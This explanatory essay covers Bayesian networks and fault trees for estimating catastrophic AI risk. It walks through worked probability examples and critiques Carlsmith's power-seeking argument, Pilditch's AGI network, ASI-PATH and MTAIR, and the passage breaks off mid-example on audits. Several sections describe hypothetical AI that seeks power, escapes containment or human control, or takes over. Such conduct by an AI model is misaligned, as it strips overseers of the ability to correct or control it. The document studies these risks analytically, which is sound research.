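# Bayesian networks for strategic and catastrophic risk, and the automated extraction of their inputs from documents

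## What a Bayesian network is and how it computes a risk

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables connected by arrows, plus a probability for each variable given the variables that point to it. From these, a computer can calculate the probability of any event in the graph and revise it when somebody observes another event. The technique has a long record in medical diagnosis, fault detection, actuarial science and intelligence analysis, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). A few researchers now apply it to the risks of advanced AI.

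Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI. Car crashes kill many people, but their probability is easy to estimate because insurers can count past crashes. A catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm with few or no past cases, which makes its probability hard to estimate. Legal definitions tend to concern severity. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most capable AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson and colleagues' summary.

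A strategic risk is one whose outcome depends on actors who respond to one another. Terrorists and hostile states, unlike floods, can observe a defender's vulnerabilities and adapt their plans. *Intelligent adversary risk analysis*, an article on bioterrorism, starts from this point. In a smaller example from Touzet and colleagues, an analyst who treats phishing attempts as independent draws from one distribution will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach, because the attacker learns from earlier failures. Even where a record of past events exists, it may mislead because it describes how people behaved before they adapted.

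In both cases, the probability can't be estimated by counting how often the same event has happened. A Bayesian network calculates it from component probabilities, some of which are supported by data and others that an expert can at least judge.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each variable in the network is a node, and each node has a set of possible states, often just "yes" and "no". An arrow from one node to another means that the first, called a parent of the second, directly influences it. No path of arrows may lead back to where it began, so the network is a directed acyclic graph. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of the node's states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has a single set of probabilities.

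The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised and named the idea. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986), he set out to represent what an expert knows about a field where most knowledge is judgement. The textbook approach was a joint distribution, a table that gives the probability of every possible combination of facts. For n true-or-false propositions, the table has 2ⁿ entries, which is over a billion for 30 propositions. Nobody could fill it in, and people are bad at judging the probability that many propositions are all true. They do much better with small conditional questions, such as how likely a complication is in a patient who has a given disease.

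Collecting small judgements has a trap of its own. Suppose an expert gives the joint probabilities for each pair among three variables. Normally, Pearl points out, no probability model fits all three pairs at once. With only two of the pairs there are many models that fit, and some questions have no answer. He found the way out in the chain rule, an identity that holds for any distribution and any ordering of the variables:

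P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Each factor has one new variable on the left and all the earlier ones on the right. That saves nothing yet, since the last factor still involves every variable. The saving comes from striking out, in each factor, every earlier variable that is not a parent:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

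The symbol ∏ means "multiply together, for every i". This product is the factorisation that defines a Bayesian network. It is valid only if, once the values of a node's parents are known, the node's other non-descendants (the variables that no path of arrows from the node can reach) give no further information about it. If this assumption holds, the expert can fill in each table separately, and the tables will combine into one consistent distribution. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a claim about independence in the world, while adding one assumes very little but gives the modeller more numbers to find.

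### A worked example

Take an invented case with three yes-or-no variables. A company may rush the release of an AI system (R). The system's safeguards may fail (S). An incident may follow (I). The arrows run R → S → I, and these are all the numbers in the model:

| Event | Condition | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rushed release (R) | none | 0.20 |
| Safeguard failure (S) | release rushed | 0.30 |
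| Safeguard failure (S) | release not rushed | 0.05 |
| Incident (I) | safeguards failed | 0.40 |
| Incident (I) | safeguards held | 0.01 |

The factorisation is P(R, S, I) = P(R) × P(S | R) × P(I | S). The probability that all three events happen is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024.

To find the overall probability of a safeguard failure, add up the two ways it can come about:

P(S) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10

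The incident works the same way, one step further along:

P(I) = 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.040 + 0.009 = 0.049

So the chance of an incident is about 4.9%. To calculate the risk, the analyst multiplies this probability by the severity of an incident. If an incident costs $10 million, the expected loss is $490,000.

Now suppose that an incident has happened and that nobody yet knows why. Of the 0.049 total, 0.040 came by way of failed safeguards, so

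P(S | I) = 0.040 / 0.049 ≈ 0.82

For the rushed release, first find how likely an incident is after one: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.127. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | I) = 0.2 × 0.127 / 0.049 ≈ 0.52

News of an incident raises the probability of a safeguard failure from 10% to 82%, and of a rushed release from 20% to 52%. Lauritzen, in *Expert Systems and Local Computation*, attributes the word "Bayesian" to this kind of reverse reasoning, from symptoms to causes. Pearl instead used the name to stress that the numbers are probabilities and come from judgement. The 82% and 52% figures describe what to believe after an observation. Predicting what would happen if a regulator banned rushed releases generally requires a different calculation, because a ban is an intervention, which sets the variable from outside.

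The model has five parameters. A full joint distribution over three yes-or-no variables has eight entries, of which seven are free because the entries must sum to one. The independence assumption accounts for the difference of two. Adding an arrow from R to I would increase the incident's table from two numbers to four and bring the total back to seven. Leaving that arrow out assumes that haste causes incidents only through its effect on the safeguards. If haste also leaves the company without a trained response team, that assumption is false, and the 0.049 is wrong even if the five inputs are accurate.

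The saving is trivial with three variables but large with ten. A joint distribution over ten binary variables has 1,023 free numbers, while a network in which no node has more than three parents needs at most 80.

Anyone can do the arithmetic above by hand, but larger networks need an algorithm. Pearl's method passed updates between neighbouring nodes and was exact for networks with at most one path between any two nodes. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, gave an exact method for networks with several paths between nodes. It works on overlapping clusters of variables and is efficient as long as the clusters stay small.

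In the printed discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, colleagues at the Royal Statistical Society admired the method but worried about its inputs. Frank Critchley counted 1,161 independent quantities in a network of just 25 nodes for diagnosing muscle disorders. That is far fewer than the 33 million-plus entries the joint distribution would have even if every node had only two states, but it is still a lot to ask of an expert. "What naive user is going to argue when 0.78653 flashes up?" Critchley asked, fearing that unreliable inputs would produce results that looked exact.

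### Chains, common causes and common effects

Three nodes connected by two arrows can form only three patterns, and larger networks are made of them. These patterns determine when learning the value of one variable should change the probability assigned to another.

The example above is a chain. Rushing and incidents are related only through the safeguards, so they become independent once the state of the safeguards is known. If investigators establish after the incident that the safeguards held, the probability of a rushed release drops from 52% to about 16%. The incident no longer affects this probability, which is slightly below the initial 20% because working safeguards are mild evidence of an unhurried release.

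In the second pattern, one variable influences two others. Suppose a rushed release also makes incomplete monitoring (M) more likely, with probability 0.5 after a rushed release and 0.1 otherwise, so that P(M) = 0.18 overall. Neither problem causes the other, but treating them as independent would give a probability of 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.018 that both occur. The correct figure is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.034, nearly twice as high. Common causes matter a great deal in safety work because they can make two layers of protection that look separate fail together. As with the chain, the dependence disappears once the middle variable is known, so in this model the two problems are independent among rushed releases and also among unhurried ones.

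Two independent causes of a common effect, by contrast, become dependent when someone observes the effect. Suppose a power cut happens if there is a cyberattack, an equipment fault, or both, and that each has an independent probability of 0.1. The probability of a power cut is then 0.19, and if one happens, the probability of an attack rises to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 53%. If engineers then find an equipment fault, the fault accounts for the power cut by itself, and the probability of an attack falls back to 10%. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Pearl adds that observing any later consequence of the common effect also makes the causes dependent, so a newspaper report of the power cut would link them too, though more weakly.

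Explaining away can mislead anyone who studies only recorded incidents. Attacks and faults occur independently, but in a file of past power cuts, each would appear mostly when the other was absent.

It also explains why people draw the arrows from cause to effect, although the mathematics does not require it. In Pearl's example, a detector goes off if any of several coins lands heads. Placing the coins first gives a graph with one arrow from each coin to the detector. Placing the detector first means that every coin needs a link to every other, because the coins are dependent once the state of the detector is known. Both graphs describe the same probabilities, but the causal one has far fewer arrows, and two people working separately would be likely to agree on it.

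### Fault trees and event trees

Before Bayesian networks had a name, engineers used two kinds of diagram to calculate the probability of accidents that had never happened. A fault tree begins with an undesired event, such as the failure of a cooling system, and works back to its causes through AND gates (every input must fail) and OR gates (one failure is enough). An event tree begins with an initiating event and works forward, branching at each point where a protective measure may succeed or fail. In an AI example, Touzet and colleagues start an event tree with the public release of a model that can write very convincing phishing messages. The tree branches on whether somebody adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether an attack reaches critical infrastructure. Each path ends in an outcome, from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power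 grid. Analysts often use fault trees to calculate the probabilities at the branches of an event tree.

The precedent for estimating the risk of catastrophe this way is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a three-year project led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nobody could measure the risks directly, because no US commercial plant had had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. Rasmussen's team used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths. They then built fault trees for the systems along those paths, using data on pump and valve failures and on errors by operators and maintenance crews, which were all common enough to count. They estimated the probability of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected by about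 1980.

The estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year could not have come from experience. The industry had about 200 reactor-years behind it without a melted core. The expected number of melts over that time is 0.01 at the estimated rate and only 0.2 at a rate twenty times worse, so the record is consistent with both. The estimate relied instead on the diagrams and the component data, and critics attacked that reliance. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, recounts what followed in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. A review committee that the Commission set up in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method, but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to a summary that passed over the uncertainty in soothing language. The Commission accepted the findings, and its staff grew wary of the technique. In 1979 an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island.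 It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Although one accident could not confirm a probability of one in 20,000, it could show that the list of pathways was useful, and the method came back into use.

Bayesian networks include fault trees as a special case. Portinale and Bobbio (2013) show how to convert one in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*. Each basic component becomes a single parentless node, even if it appears in several places in the tree. Each gate also becomes a node, and the connections stay the same. A gate's table gives failure a probability of 1 if all its parents have failed (for an AND gate) or at least one has (for an OR gate), and 0 otherwise. A fault tree is thus a network in which every gate's table contains only zeros and ones.

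Portinale and Bobbio tried this on an industrial controller with three parallel channels, a majority-voting device and two power supplies. The fault tree and the network both give a probability of 0.22 that the whole system has failed after 400,000 hours of operation. The network can then infer the likely causes of a failure. Given that the system has failed, the probability that a particular processor is faulty rises from 0.18 to 0.38. Before a system failure is observed, an input unit is slightly more likely to be faulty than an output unit (0.106 against 0.093). Afterwards, the output unit is more likely to be faulty (0.20 against 0.17), because the design has more backup on the input side. A repair crew that went by the original failure rates would therefore check the input unit before the output unit, even though the output unit is more likely to be faulty.

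The conditional probabilities in a Bayesian network can also take values between 0 and 1. Suppose the controller has access to a third power supply, shared with other systems, that is free 30% of the time. If the controller loses both of its own supplies, its probability of failure is then 0.7, instead of the 1 in the fault tree. Nodes can have more than two states, so a safeguard may be intact, degraded or absent. Most important for catastrophic risk, components need not be independent. Portinale and Bobbio call the independence assumption the major weak point of fault trees. In a Bayesian network, a shared cause becomes one more node, with arrows to everything it affects.

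This freedom can require more computation. Shachter and Bertrand (2013), in *Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams*, observe that a fault tree's rigid independence assumptions make it quick to analyse, in time proportional to its size, but are too restrictive for most problems. Relaxing them adds paths between the components and the final event, and can make the analysis much harder.

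Event trees need a clear triggering event, and according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), there may be none if people lose control of AI systems gradually. A Bayesian network doesn't need one, because it can have any number of parentless nodes and none of them has to represent the event that starts the sequence. However, someone still has to name its variables in advance.

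Jackson and colleagues see two main advantages in using Bayesian networks for AI risk. The networks make explicit how later stages of an attack depend on earlier ones, and they can be updated with new evidence from tests or incidents. They also note that a node's table can grow exponentially as parents are added, and that a standard network cannot directly show an attacker and a defender adapting to each other, because its arrows may not form a loop. This second limitation is a serious gap for strategic risk. Modellers who want to represent the choices themselves need an extension such as the influence diagram, which adds nodes for decisions and for the value of outcomes.

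## Representing AI risk factors that depend on one another

Suppose a company protects its AI system with two safeguards, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together 1% of the time. Now add a common cause, such as an understaffed safety team, with a probability of 0.1. When the team is understaffed, each safeguard fails with probability 0.55, and otherwise with probability 0.05. The failure rate of each is still 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.10. The joint rate, however, is now

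0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.0325

or 3.25%. Testing either safeguard by itself would not reveal the difference, because each one fails 10% of the time in both cases.

| Event | Independent failures | With the common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One particular safeguard fails | 10% | 10% |
| Both safeguards fail | 1% | 3.25% |
| At least one of the two fails | 19% | 16.75% |
| All three fail, if the company adds a third of the same kind | 0.1% | 1.7% |

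Ignoring dependence can make a risk estimate too low or too high, because the common cause concentrates the failures on fewer occasions. The risk is higher than an estimate that assumes independence if the company needs only one of the two safeguards to hold, and slightly lower if it needs both.

Dependence also changes which precautions are worth taking. A third safeguard would cut the chance of total failure tenfold if it failed independently of the others, but with the common cause it cuts that chance by only about half, from 3.25% to 1.7%. Keeping the safety team fully staffed would reduce the joint failure rate of the original two safeguards to 0.25% without adding a third.

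### Carlsmith's chain of premises

One way to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from AI is to split the path to it into steps and multiply their probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) did this for the worry that a capable AI system with the wrong objectives might try to gain and keep power over people, since power helps with almost any objective. He estimated the probability that this would cause an existential catastrophe (an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity) by 2070. His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

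| Premise | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at important tasks, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
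| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He treated all these numbers as rough. With low-end and high-end inputs, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

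Carlsmith's calculation applies the chain rule, so it allows for dependence between premises, though critics sometimes object that multiplying premises treats them as independent. The difficulty is that a person has to estimate the probability of each premise while imagining that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith lists three possible biases. People may fail to update fully on the earlier premises, they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and the conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false.

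A hidden common cause shows how the failure to update works. In Carlsmith's discussion, competition between developers bears on premises 3, 4 and 5. It tempts companies to deploy systems they don't fully trust, pushes others to follow, and puts cautious companies at a disadvantage when something has to be corrected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that competition is equally likely to be fierce or mild:

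| Premise | If competition is fierce | If competition is mild | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The averages match Carlsmith's figures. Multiplying them as if each step took place in an average world gives 40% × 65% × 40% = 10.4%. But if premise 3 is true, the probability of fierce competition rises to 75%, so the right figure for premise 4 is 72.5%. If premise 4 is also true, fierce competition is more likely still, and the right figure for premise 5 is 53%. The three premises together then have a probability of 15.4%, and the final estimate rises from 5.1% to 7.6%. Carlsmith may already have made such an adjustment in his head, but nobody can tell from his six numbers. In a Bayesian network, competition would have its own node and the computer would make the adjustment.

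The reluctance to give high probabilities matters more as the number of premises grows. If a cautious person never goes above 90%, an argument with ten premises can't come out above 35%, however strong the premises are. The number of premises is also partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides a closely related argument differently, and includes a separate claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since he was already used to the longer version. He also pointed out that using too few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong.

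The remaining bias, that the conclusion can be true even when some premises are false, comes from missing rows in the probability tables. A full network of six yes-or-no variables, each depending on all the earlier ones, needs 63 numbers. Carlsmith gives six, one for each premise when all the earlier premises are true, so every other route to catastrophe is assigned zero probability. For example, a laboratory might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls the product of these six numbers a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

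Carlsmith leaves out other routes to disaster because he chose a narrower subject. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes disasters in which AI helps a totalitarian system gain absolute control, makes wars worse, or leaves civilisation so fragile that it later collapses. An estimate of the total risk from AI would also have to include these, along with any causes they share with Carlsmith's scenario.

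### Pilditch's network

In *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, Toby Pilditch argued that a chain oversimplifies the problem because events usually have several causes and one cause often has several effects. He describes himself as an expert on modelling complex inference problems, not on AI, and he took many of his model's inputs from other people's work. He entered the model in a prize competition on the future of AI.

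The network has 11 yes-or-no variables and is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning an AI system capable enough to raise concerns about misaligned goals and escape from human control. Pilditch borrowed his categories from legal reasoning, where investigators ask whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity. He added existence and incentive because AGI doesn't exist yet and people would have to build it. The table gives his central values for 2070. The probability is zero where a necessary condition is missing.

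| Role | Variable | Parents | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Feasibility: the computing power and money for AGI are available | none | 65% |
| Input | Design: there is a workable design for an AGI that plans and has strategic awareness | none | 65% |
| Input | Opacity: users cannot recognise the AGI's dangerous features | none | 50% |
| Input | Blindness: users do not understand the surrounding system well enough to spot problems | none | 40% |
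| Input | Susceptibility: the surrounding system gives an AGI the levers to cause a catastrophe | none | 20% |
| Motive | The AGI has misaligned goals | design, blindness | 80% with blindness, 60% without |
| Opportunity | The AGI can get around human control | design, blindness | 80% with blindness, 60% without |
| Means | The AGI has enough power to cause a catastrophe | design, susceptibility | 100% |
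| Incentive | People want to build and deploy AGI | opacity, motive, opportunity, means | 1% to 80% |
| Existence | Developers build an AGI | feasibility, design, incentive | 95% with incentive, 50% without |
| Outcome | A misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe | motive, opportunity, means, existence, incentive | 95% with incentive, 10% without |

Pilditch's tables have 73 entries, 43 of which must logically be zero, leaving 30 to fill in. He took the 65% for feasibility from earlier forecasts of computing power, and used Carlsmith for the design, the basic 80% incentive, and the 95% at the end. Other values are his own placeholders. He coloured the table entries to show whether each came from logic, existing analyses, or his own judgement.

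Pilditch gave each uncertain input a probability distribution. For example, the distribution for each of the five parentless variables has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points in 2070. The central values of these variables rise in a straight line to their 2070 levels and then keep rising. For every year, a program drew a value for each input, ran the network, and recorded the result, repeating this 10,000 times.

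| Event | By 2070 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers build an AGI | 31.55% ± 10.02 | 58.12% ± 11.63 |
| A misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe | 1.68% ± 1.25 | 6.53% ± 4.32 |
| The same, given that developers have built an AGI | 5.32% ± 3.42 | 11.22% ± 6.86 |

The ranges are one standard deviation either way. The last row follows from the first two. An AGI can't cause a catastrophe unless someone builds it, so the conditional figure is the second row divided by the first (1.68 / 31.55 = 5.3%).

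These results demonstrate a method and should not be used as a current forecast. The main borrowed inputs date from 2020 and 2021, and straight-line growth was assumed for convenience. Pilditch also calculated each year separately, so a near miss in one year has no effect on the next.

The 2070 result is simple enough to check by hand. With the central values, the probability of catastrophe is the product of

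- 0.65 for feasibility and 0.65 for design;
- 0.20 for susceptibility;
- 0.472 for misaligned goals and escape from control together, which is 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6²;
- 0.395 for developers building the AGI and a catastrophe following, averaged over whether people want to deploy it.

This comes to about 1.6%, close to the simulated 1.68%.

The network shows the importance of the design as a common cause, which a list of separate probabilities would hide. Without a workable design, there can be no AGI, no misaligned goals, no escape from control and no dangerous power. At the central values, these four conditions have overall probabilities of roughly 32%, 44%, 44% and 13%. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives 0.8%, because this counts doubt about the design four times. The network counts it once and gives 2.7%. Pilditch warns mainly that ignoring structure inflates estimates,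 but here it would have reduced the estimate to less than a third of the network's figure.

The network also represents people's reaction to danger. The probability that users want an AGI falls from 80% to 1% if they can see that it has misaligned goals and that they can't control it. Setting opacity to "yes" therefore gives a catastrophe probability of about 2.9%, and setting it to "no" gives about 0.2%. The size of that gap comes from Pilditch's placeholder values, which he calls speculative, but researchers could study how much buyers and developers would restrain themselves if they knew an AGI was misaligned and uncontrollable.

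The network's treatment of feasibility and design is easier to dispute. They have no arrow between them and no common parent, so the network treats them as independent and multiplies 65% by 65% to get 42%. But Carlsmith's 65% already covered both, since it was his probability that building such systems would become possible and affordable. Pilditch applied the figure once to the resources and again to the design, which arguably counts the same doubt twice. If feasibility and design were always either both true or both false, the hand calculation would give 2.4% instead of 1.6%.

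The estimated risk is also directly proportional to susceptibility, which is set at 20%. Pilditch had no existing estimate of susceptibility to use. He listed arguments on several sides, such as growing connections between systems and the possibility that countries will close off their systems after an accident, and recommended more research.

The network also doesn't solve the problem of alternative routes. Its last table gives catastrophe zero probability unless the AGI exists, has misaligned goals, can escape control and has enough power. The model therefore excludes catastrophes caused by an AGI still under its operators' control or by several weaker systems. The ± ranges don't cover these omissions, because every simulated run uses the same arrows. The ranges may be too narrow even for uncertainty about the inputs. Someone who is optimistic about AI progress will probably give high values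 for both feasibility and design, and independent draws would miss this correlation. Carlsmith tried sampling on his own premises and noted the same weakness.

### What adding a parent can change

Pilditch's 1.68% is about a third of Carlsmith's original 5%, and it is tempting to credit the difference to better structure. Pilditch encourages this reading with a toy example. Suppose the probability that an AGI is feasible is 30%, and that if it is feasible, developers will build one with probability 80%. The probability that they build one is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. Next, he adds a second parent, incentive, with a probability of 60%. If an AGI is feasible, developers build it with probability 90% when there is an incentive and 5% when there isn't:

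0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.168

Including the incentive lowers the answer from 24% to about 17%. Pilditch describes the overestimate that comes from leaving it out as a systematic error.

The arithmetic is right, but the explanation is wrong, because adding a parent can't change an event's overall probability if the old and new numbers are consistent. The 80% was already an average over cases with and without an incentive, whether or not the person who gave it thought about incentives. The new numbers average to 56%, so the person has lowered their estimate of how likely developers are to build a feasible AGI, which accounts for the whole drop.

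The two sets of numbers contradict each other. With a 60% chance of an incentive and a 5% chance of a build without one, the overall probability of a build can't exceed 62%, even if developers are certain to build an AGI whenever there is an incentive. To recover 80% while keeping the 90% and the 5%, the probability of an incentive would have to be about 88%. The extra node exposes this contradiction, and the expert has to decide which number to revise. They might conclude that they had forgotten about incentives and that 56% is a better estimate than 80%, or they might just as well decide that 60% was too low for the incentive, in which case the original 24% stands.

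The same reasoning applies to the gap between Carlsmith and Pilditch. They disagree about numbers as well as arrows, and the 20% for susceptibility and the second 65% account for much of the gap. If Pilditch's tables had been consistent with all of Carlsmith's judgements, his network would have reproduced Carlsmith's 5%.

Breaking a question into smaller ones improves an estimate only if people are better at answering the smaller questions. Numerical models of AI misuse, such as the one in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, depend on this assumption. Jakub Krys, a risk modeller, reports from workshops with experts that detailed models elicit better estimates than a single broad question about annual risk. His report is evidence about what experts find easier, which is some reason to expect better answers, but nobody can yet compare the answers with recorded outcomes. Krys adds that the model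 must also combine the small estimates reliably into the final one. A detailed network that omits a common cause could fail to do this even if every expert answered well.

### Maps of the routes to catastrophe

Some researchers have worked on the structure first and left the probabilities for later. Some evidence suggests that much of the disagreement is about structure. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared optimists and pessimists in three debates about AI and found that disagreements about causes were overrepresented in all of them. In the debate on existential risk, it identified 38 causal mechanisms on one side and 32 on the other. Averaging the two sides' probabilities would hide that they have different mechanisms in mind.

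Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one of the early maps, which they called ASI-PATH. Artificial superintelligence is AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The map covers scenarios in which people create a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself repeatedly until it becomes superintelligent. ASI-PATH is a fault tree with the catastrophe at the top. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

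- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- people create a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

Lower layers break these conditions down. A seed AI might come from either a new design or a complete emulation of a human brain, so the tree includes alternative routes that a single chain would leave out. Emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form, and running the digital version.

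Barrett and Baum attached influence diagrams to this tree, with decision nodes for five kinds of intervention, such as research review boards and funding for safety research. Review boards affect several branches. They could stop a project from creating a seed AI, or require it to use some form of containment, so the quality of review is a common cause of success or failure at both points. The diagrams are compact, but they would need many numbers. Encouraging safety research, for example, acts through 30 links, because there are three approaches to safe goals and each can fail in five ways, either before or during the AI's self-improvement.

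A common cause can also push two failures in opposite directions. Barrett and Baum note that a seed AI created early might improve itself more slowly, because it would run on weaker hardware, and so be easier to contain. But people would also have less time to design safe goals for it. If both effects are real, failures of containment and of goal safety would tend to occur in different scenarios, and multiplying their overall probabilities would overstate the risk that both occur.

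For some parts of the tree, Barrett and Baum didn't know which logic to use. They list four types of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI improves, and openness to further training. Any one of these might be enough, or all four might be necessary, so they drew the gate as "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. Choosing the wrong gate can cause a large error that better estimates for the individual measures wouldn't correct. Suppose each measure fails half the time, independently. The overall failure rate is about 6% (0.5⁴) if one success is enough, but 94% if all four must succeed.

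It is easy to get a gate wrong even when its logic seems clear. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they restate this as both having failed. If each barrier failed independently 10% of the time, the probability of containment failing would be 19% under the first version and 1% under the second.

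The variables in ASI-PATH are only true or false, with no probabilities. Barrett and Baum said this was because many of the parameters were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would take significant research beyond the paper's scope. They thought someone should do this research, and do it carefully, but that the model could meanwhile help people see which early events to watch for.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), whose team included Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and David Manheim, started from a diagram of disputed questions that Cottier and Rohin Shah had drawn in 2019. Manheim (2021) writes in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* that the project aimed to map how the main hypotheses in debates about catastrophic AI risk relate to one another, and to turn the map into software that can take probabilities. The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial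 program for decision models, as a directed acyclic graph with smaller graphs inside its main nodes.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes the map's contents. It begins with analogies, such as human evolution, and general beliefs about intelligence. It then covers the technologies that could lead to high-level machine intelligence, how quickly such systems might improve, whether training could produce systems that pursue objectives of their own, and how far safety research would help. The last part covers how things could go wrong, including a takeover by one AI system or a coalition of them, and a gradual loss of control without a takeover.

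Such a map shows how the answer to one disputed question affects the answers to others. Whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design a successor. That affects how suddenly its abilities could grow, and so the chance of catastrophe. Two people who disagree about the final probability can trace their disagreement back to the question where it began.

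The arrows in MTAIR's map show which beliefs inform which others, and they don't always run from cause to effect. Such arrows are enough for calculating and updating probabilities, but not for predicting the effect of a policy, because a policy is an intervention. Before using the map for planning, which was one of the team's purposes, someone would have to check which arrows are causal.

MTAIR went further in quantifying its model than ASI-PATH did, though not as far as Pilditch. The 2022 report describes a first software version that could accept probabilities. The team planned to ask experts for values, let users replace them with their own, and calculate the results by repeated random sampling. According to Meyer's *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the team's software demonstration used Carlsmith's already quantified model as its "inside view", the part that models the steps to catastrophe,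 and weighed it against general prior estimates.

The team explained in 2021 why it had not simply asked experts to fill in the rest. Experts used key terms differently, or rejected them, so their answers to the same question might concern different things. People who weren't already worried about a risk often didn't know the specialist concept for it, and leaving them out would bias the result. The researchers best placed to answer had little time. Many of the questions concern the distant future or may never have a clear answer, so nobody could check who was right.

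So the team started with the concepts. It designed an exercise in which experts sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. At that point, the team had tried the exercise only on its own members, and had found no good way to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion. Disputes about definitions are an obstacle for any network, because people can't give a node a meaningful probability until they agree on what it means. *Why They Disagree* traced part of the causal dispute in a debate about AI companions to a disagreement over what counts as a genuine relationship.

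The work was also slow. In the *Preface*, Meyer credits the MTAIR team with showing that people could model arguments about AI risk formally, though the process was "arduously manual". Meyer's project, AMTAIR, aims to extract arguments such as Carlsmith's from text automatically.

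## Policy levers and actors who respond to them

A government considering a safety rule needs to know how much the rule would reduce the risk. Analysts can calculate this with a Bayesian network if its arrows run from cause to effect, but the calculation differs from updating on an observation. In the earlier example of a rushed release, learning that the safeguards held lowered the probability of haste from 20% to about 16%. If engineers instead installed safeguards that could not fail, the probability of haste would stay at 20%, because the state of the safeguards doesn't affect how fast the company works.

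Installing perfect safeguards is an intervention. Pearl writes the probability of c when someone makes a true as P(c | do(a)), to distinguish it from P(c | a), the probability of c for someone who learns that a is true. To calculate the effect of an intervention, the modeller deletes the arrows into the variable, fixes its value, and leaves the other variables' probability tables unchanged.

The direction of the arrows now matters. A network with an arrow from the safeguards to haste could reproduce every probability in the example, with a 60% chance of haste when the safeguards fail and a 16% chance when they hold. But it would predict that perfect safeguards make companies hurry less, and no amount of passively collected data on these two variables alone could reveal the mistake.

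### Observing audits and requiring them

A hypothetical AI developer may or may not submit to outside audits. It is under either high or low pressure to beat its rivals, with probability 0.5 each. This race pressure makes a catastrophe more likely and makes the developer less willing to spend time on an audit.

| Race pressure | Probability that the developer adopts audits | Catastrophe with audits | Catastrophe without audits |
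| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| Low | 80% | 1% | 2% |

An analyst who has records of many such developers, but doesn't know what pressure each was under, would compare those with audits to those without. Of the developers with audits, 80% are under low pressure, so their risk is

P(c | audits) = 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.024

Of those without audits, 80% are under high pressure:

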